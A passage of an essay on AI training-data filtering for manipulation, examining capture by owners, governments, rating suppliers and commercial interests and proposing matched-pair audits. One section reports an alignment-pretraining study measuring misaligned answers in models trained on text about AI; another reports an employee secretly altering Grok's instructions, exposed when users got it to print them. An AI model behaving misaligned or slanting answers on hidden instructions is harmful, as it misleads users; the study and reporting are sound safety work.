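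Wikipedia's volunteers accept these decisions largely because anyone who dislikes one can read the reasons and ask for a new discussion. Outsiders often don't accept them. The *Mail* complained that only a few dozen of Wikipedia's millions of registered editors had taken part, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected to the decision about the ADL. People can also organise elsewhere to win an open discussion. A developer who borrowed the list to choose training text would be using it for a different purpose, because the editors decide whether a source can support a statement in an encyclopedia. A tabloid that is a bad source to cite can still teach a model a lot about how people talk about football.

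Social media companies decide privately which accounts belong to influence operations, then publish the results. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) traces their regular reports on these operations to the pressure that followed Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. The reports are most convincing when outsiders can check the evidence. Twitter released the posts themselves, and an independent researcher was the first to notice that something was wrong with its attribution of 228 accounts to Russia. In 2019 Twitter admitted the mistake and said it now thought the accounts were connected to Venezuela.

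By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three. These counts are weak evidence of where the campaigns were, because each company used its own definition and outsiders couldn't see what it had left out. François and douek point out that a company can also avoid a detailed report by classifying a campaign as spam. A developer could do the same by calling a removal "quality filtering", which attracts far less attention than a decision about manipulation.

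Relying on tips can also bias enforcement. François and douek describe how the French government sent Facebook evidence about Russian campaigns in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own campaign there. The French evidence may have been accurate, but a developer that acts only on the tips it receives will mostly catch the opponents of whoever sends them, even if its rule is neutral.

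Ratings by politically mixed groups of ordinary people are the best answer to the charge that experts favour one side. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Neither party can easily call such a panel rigged. But the panel shares the public's distrust of unfamiliar sites, and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans don't make it balanced between Israelis and Palestinians, or between Russians and Ukrainians.

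A mixed panel could help with a case like Hanover's, though it can't discover who secretly paid for a website. A developer could show the panel one of the reports and ask who they think produced it. If most of them answered "an independent institute", the developer would have evidence that the small print didn't make the source clear, without having to decide anything about Gaza.

### Which tests can meet these conditions

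A developer's decision is easier to defend if people on both sides can accept the reason for it, the developer can know the relevant facts, and the publisher can respond to the evidence. How well a test can meet these conditions depends on what it measures.

| | Concealment, payment and coordination | Settled factual claims | Disputed claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can both sides accept the reason? | Usually, if the rule covers both sides' ways of hiding | Often, though some people reject the evidence | No |
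| Can the developer know? | Yes for a public false identity, seldom for secret payments | Yes, with good evidence | Not reliably |
| Can the publisher answer? | Yes, if it can see the evidence | Yes, by producing better evidence | Only by winning the dispute |

Viewpoint-neutral tests also have more democratic support, at least in the United States. Legislators and regulators have required sponsors to identify themselves in broadcasts, advertisements and work for foreign governments, so a developer who penalises hidden sponsorship extends a principle that public bodies chose. No American public body keeps a list of false political claims that developers could use, and Barthold's argument is a good reason not to want one.

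The case for following knowledge over objections is strongest when the facts are settled. A developer doesn't need the seller's consent to downweight pages promoting a fake cancer cure, but it should publish the evidence and correct mistakes. When a claim is disputed, the developer's freedom as an editor may give it the right to favor one side, but none of the other three views gives it good grounds to do so. It would do better to leave both sides at full weight and apply the same cap on repeated text to each.

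A developer that uses a viewpoint-neutral test still has to make a value judgement about how many honest pages it is willing to lose for each campaign page it catches. Engineers can estimate that number for each possible cut-off, but they have no special authority to say which number is acceptable. A public panel would be better placed to choose, provided it included people whose pages the test is likely to flag by mistake.

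## What would stop a developer from filtering in its own interest?

A public panel can choose a sensible cut-off and still have little influence, because the developer decides which sites to test and what the words in the rule mean. A rule against manipulation could therefore serve the interests of the developer, its owner, a government or a company that sells ratings. The evidence for this is strongest for owners and governments. The accusations against a ratings company are disputed, and nobody has shown that a developer filtered text to protect its own business, though it would have a motive. Filters on training data are usually secret, so much of the evidence comes from chatbot instructions, an encyclopedia or advertising.

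### Owners

In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that more political violence in the United States had come from the right than the left since 2016. Gold's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* reports that Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although the chatbot had cited government data. Within three days he promised a new version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* explains that the model would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain it on the result. Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on. PolitiFact found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

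Musk defends the plan by saying that models trained on uncorrected text learn "far too much garbage". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Grok would "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context". Any developer who filters out misinformation could say the same. This plan is suspicious because it followed an answer that Grok's owner disliked. Outsiders don't know how much of it xAI has carried out.

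They can examine Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok made by a similar method and xAI launched that October. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles with Wikipedia's. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

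Wikipedia's list is a questionable measure here, because Musk accuses Wikipedia's editors of bias and Triedman does contract work for a branch of the foundation that runs the site. But the combined ratings from Lin and colleagues gave a similar result. The lowest-rated sites had three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, though Grokipedia's share was still only 0.03%. Some of these citations aren't endorsements. Indicator quotes a Grokipedia passage that names InfoWars as one of the outlets that spread a conspiracy theory about the Clintons.

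The articles' slant varies with the politician's own views, so it doesn't simply favour Musk's side. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on the two sites. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author had written it. Grokipedia moves the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative ones' further right. It gives no extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money.

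An earlier incident is a clearer case of capture. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The company confirmed this, called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Users had discovered the change by getting Grok to print its instructions. They could not have discovered the same rule in a training filter this way, because the rule would not have appeared in those instructions.

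### Governments

China regulates training data directly. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee told developers to assess each source before collecting from it, and to avoid any source where more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful. A national standard followed in 2025. The content it covers includes incitement to subvert state power and damage to the country's image, but also discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of intellectual property.

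The 5% limit is the same for every source, but the definition of what counts towards it is political. Suppose a newspaper's archive has 10,000 articles, and 600 criticise the leadership in ways that the authorities consider subversive. That is 6%, so the developer has to leave out the whole archive, including 9,400 articles about other things. A newspaper with 600 articles praising the leadership wouldn't be excluded for them. The government justifies this by saying that AI has to develop safely, and its 2023 regulation on generative AI commits it to giving development and security equal importance. Many other countries also restrict some of the listed content, but that doesn't justify the parts that protect the government from criticism.

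The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order singles out only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer could reasonably conclude that it is less likely to lose a contract over a slant in the other direction.

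The order does cite a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. Neither the order nor the guidance tells developers what to train on. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer worried about its contracts might change the training data for the model all its customers use. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

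### Suppliers

A developer who buys website ratings relies on a firm that may be politically biased or come under outside pressure. NewsGuard has been in a dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since May 2025, when the agency demanded records of its ratings, methods and communications. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had accused the company of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and of giving major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard replied in a petition that many left-leaning outlets score lower than comparable conservative ones, and that Fox News, for example, scores higher than MSNBC.

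The FTC also used the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to restrict the company's business, approving it on terms that in effect stopped them from using NewsGuard. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* reports that the first draft of those terms had no such clause, and that Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, had asked the FTC to make them cover NewsGuard.

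In April 2026 the FTC accused three more advertising groups of agreeing on common standards against "misinformation" instead of competing over them. It alleged that firms like NewsGuard had used the label to cut off money to disfavoured political views. The groups settled. The law firm Proskauer says the orders stop agencies from using lists that sort publishers on prohibited grounds, unless an individual advertiser expressly asks for one. Those grounds include views about whether a publisher's reporting is accurate and follows journalistic standards. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said in MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards* that his company didn't work with the agencies that had settled. The FTC has since reached a similar settlement with Havas, so the six largest agencies are now all under such orders.

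NewsGuard had sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* gives the sequence of events. The FTC dropped its demand for records on 16 April, saying that the settlements had made them unnecessary. A federal judge then refused to block the merger condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges also asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused.

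The FTC objects that NewsGuard's opinions spread through its customers, and NewsGuard objects that the government drives customers away from a supplier it dislikes. The FTC has a point about shared standards, because if most developers bought the same list, the supplier's mistakes would end up in most models. But Ferguson had publicly taken sides before the investigation began, which makes him a poor judge of whether the ratings are fair. The orders don't apply to AI developers, but they show developers what could happen to a company that buys such ratings. They also give rating firms a reason to rate outlets with powerful allies more leniently.

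### Commercial interests

Developers have an interest in what their models learn about the developers themselves. The web contains criticism of their products, reports of lawsuits against them and arguments for regulating them. Some publishers are also their business partners or opponents in court. OpenAI pays News Corp for its journalism, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI. A model could learn more from outlets that have a licensing deal without anyone intending to favour them. No public evidence shows that a developer has downweighted its critics.

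Text about the dangers of AI is a harder case, because a developer could have an honest safety reason for a filter that also helps its business. In March 2025 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that models might learn to misbehave from the many texts predicting that they will, and suggested filtering as one possible remedy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea by training models on 550 billion tokens, either with text about AI included or with a blocklist used to remove it. The models trained on filtered text misbehaved less often in tests. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 1% of the training text, worked much better, cutting the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

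Critics of filtering replied that a model also learns from this text which kinds of AI behaviour people object to. Without it, the model might not recognise its own bad behaviour, and would be less useful to anyone studying AI risk or advising a government about it. The researchers behind the experiment largely accept this argument and don't expect to recommend filtering.

A developer who adds thousands of stories about trustworthy AI to the training data may also get a model that tells voters AI needs little regulation. The developer could check for this by training one version of the model with the stories and one without, then asking both about AI laws, AI accidents and the company itself. If the stories improve the model's behaviour without changing its opinions on these subjects, the developer's explanation that it added them for safety is more believable.

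### Which tests are easier to bend?

A developer can change what a content-based test filters out by redefining its terms. The meanings of Musk's "falsehoods", China's "unlawful" content and the US order's "ideological" bias all depend on who interprets them. Critics can object to the definition, but they can't easily show that the developer has broken its own rule, because the developer decides what the rule means.

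A developer can more easily skew a viewpoint-neutral test by choosing whom to investigate. The Intercept reported in 2022 that the US military's Central Command had asked Twitter in 2017 to exempt 52 Arabic-language accounts from its spam filters, and that Twitter had agreed. The accounts were then open about their connection to the military. Some later hid it and stayed online for years, while Twitter was publicly removing Russian and Iranian networks for the same kind of deception.

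Enforcement isn't always one-sided. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed a network that promoted American interests abroad, and Meta linked it to people associated with the US military. Meta has also removed networks run from Ukraine and by an Israeli firm. These cases weaken the claim that companies never act against allies, but don't show that the companies look equally hard for allied campaigns.

A developer can also bias a neutral test by copying a list from a partisan source. TildeOpen's developers removed EU-sanctioned domains from their training data. The EU had public reasons for those sanctions, but it sanctions its adversaries, so the list would be very unlikely to include a deceptive site run by a member government.

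Neutral tests also contain vague words. A reviewer who sympathises with Israel might find the Hanover Institute's small print clear enough, then decide that the same small print on an Iranian site is too easy to miss. Twitter's label on NPR likewise depended on what counted as state control.

A developer can apply either kind of test unfairly, but the unfairness is easier to prove if the test is neutral. If a developer penalises false identities, a critic can point to an allied campaign that used them and kept its full weight. The critic doesn't have to show who was right about the war. This works only if outsiders can see the rule and its results, which they usually can't.

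### What developers disclose

Commercial developers disclose broad categories of data. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a long report on the model's training and testing) lists the training data as public web pages, data from third parties, users and contractors, and artificial data. According to the card, the company filtered this data with methods including deduplication and classification. OpenAI's cards for its GPT-5 models describe filters for quality, personal information and harmful material such as sexual content involving children. None of these cards lists the removed sites or the weights given to those that remain.

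A few developers disclose more. Meta's threat reports name some of the influence operations that Meta says it filters out of training data, but readers can't tell which domains it removed. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases where Claude has presented low-quality sources to users, and tries to make them less likely. That statement is about search rather than training data, and "low-quality" is vague. The Olmo developers publish their data and code, so a critic can check what the filters did to a particular site.

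The law now requires some disclosure. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets since January 2026.

| What an outsider might ask | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
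| Where did the text come from? | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of domains the developer crawled itself, by amount of text (fewer for small companies) | A general summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets |
| Which sites did the developer remove? | Not required | Not required |
| How much did each site count? | Not required | Not required |
| Why did it filter the text? | Its measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content | Whether it cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
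| Did it use text written by AI? | Yes, with some detail | Yes, in general terms |

If xAI trained a model on a rewritten version of human knowledge, both documents should reveal that it used artificial text, but they wouldn't show which "falsehoods" Grok had deleted. A developer who gave Iranian sites a weight of 0.1 and similar Israeli ones a weight of 1 could comply with both laws without disclosing the weights. Even a newspaper's absence from the documents would prove little, because it may have blocked the crawler, or its text may have come from a public dataset such as Common Crawl, in which case the developer can list just the dataset's name.

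The AI Act requires technical documentation of how developers obtained, selected and filtered their data. European regulators can ask for this documentation, which goes beyond what the public sees. It could expose a biased filter, but relying on it also means trusting a government with the evidence. In December 2025 xAI sued to block the California law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

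### A matched-pair audit

An auditor can test whether the side a campaign takes changes the filtering decision, even without knowing the developer's motives. Economists have long used similar tests to study hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent American employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with names common among white people got about 50% more calls than those with names common among black people.

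To test a training filter, the auditor would invent pairs of campaigns. In one pair, each campaign might have six sites, all registered on the same day and making the same false claim to be independent newsrooms, but one campaign would argue for the Israeli government and the other for the Iranian government. The articles should match in length, tone and quality of evidence, and speakers of the relevant languages should check that neither version is accidentally cruder. The auditor would add the pages to a private copy of the crawl to avoid publishing more propaganda. The staff reviewing flagged sites wouldn't know which were tests.

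Suppose the auditor makes 200 such pairs, and the developer's process has two stages, a classifier and a human review.

| | Pro-Iranian version | Pro-Israeli version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns tested | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 170 | 168 |
| Cleared by reviewers | 10 | 38 |
| Still flagged at the end | 160 (80%) | 130 (65%) |

The classifier treats the two sides almost equally, but the reviewers clear the pro-Israeli version nearly four times as often. If flagged text gets a weight of 0.1 and other text a weight of 1, the pro-Iranian campaigns have an average weight of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The pro-Israeli ones have an average weight of 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.415, so they count about 48% more.

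To see whether this could be luck, the auditor looks at the pairs in which the developer flagged only one version. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the developer flagged both versions in 120, neither in 30, only the pro-Iranian version in 40, and only the pro-Israeli version in 10. If the side made no difference, the last 50 pairs should split about evenly, like 50 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 40,000 audits. A split of 32 to 18 would be much less convincing, even though the developer would have flagged the pro-Iranian versions seven percentage points more often. The auditor would need more pairs to detect a bias of that size reliably.

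A developer might reply that reviewers are right to be more suspicious of pro-Iranian sites because Iran runs more deceptive campaigns than Israel. That suspicion could make their guesses more accurate on average. But both sites in each of these pairs show the same evidence of deception, so the reviewers are treating the side a site takes as evidence, and the rule is no longer viewpoint-neutral. The developer would have to admit this and defend it. It would also need to test pairs of honest sites, because suspicious reviewers may be penalising Iranian writers who have deceived nobody.

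The audit measures only what happens to campaigns that enter the process, so it would also miss a developer that favours one side by never looking for that side's campaigns. To test for this, the auditor could submit equally good tips about real campaigns on both sides and see which ones the developer follows up. The fake local news sites that both American parties have built would be suitable examples.

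Developers already use matched pairs to test what their models say. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair seeking similar help from opposite political positions, and compares the model's answers. No developer appears to have published such a test of its training filter.

### Rules, records and separation

A matched-pair audit is most useful if outsiders know the rule and can look up what the developer did. For each site it penalises, the developer could record the rule it applied, the evidence, the site's weight before and after, and who approved the change. It could then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole record before training starts. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the developer later alters a line, an auditor with access to the record will see that the record no longer matches the fingerprint.

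| Safeguard | Does it exist? | How a developer could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules | Yes for open projects such as Olmo; only general descriptions from the big commercial developers | Apply a fair rule to one side |
| Records open to auditors | Partly: EU regulators can request documentation; access for independent auditors is a proposal | Describe a political removal as quality filtering |
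| Matched-pair tests | Yes for models' answers; a proposal for training filters | Look for only one side's campaigns |
| Separating those who set the rule from those who gain by it | A proposal for training data | Overrule or replace the people in charge |

Keeping filtering decisions separate from a company's owner matters most when the owner wants to skew them. In 2020, Meta set up an Oversight Board that can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, and a trust that Meta funded pays for the board. A similar board could decide what counts as manipulation in training data. But it would depend on the company's continued cooperation, and an owner as powerful as Musk might not create one.

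A developer could give up some control over filtering decisions without a new institution. It could promise never to use its manipulation filter on text about itself, its owner, its competitors or AI regulation unless an outsider had approved the decision. Few pages would need this review. The instruction that an xAI employee gave Grok in February 2025 would have broken such a promise if it had been a training filter. An owner could still overrule the outsider, but the developer should publish any such decision so that users know about it.
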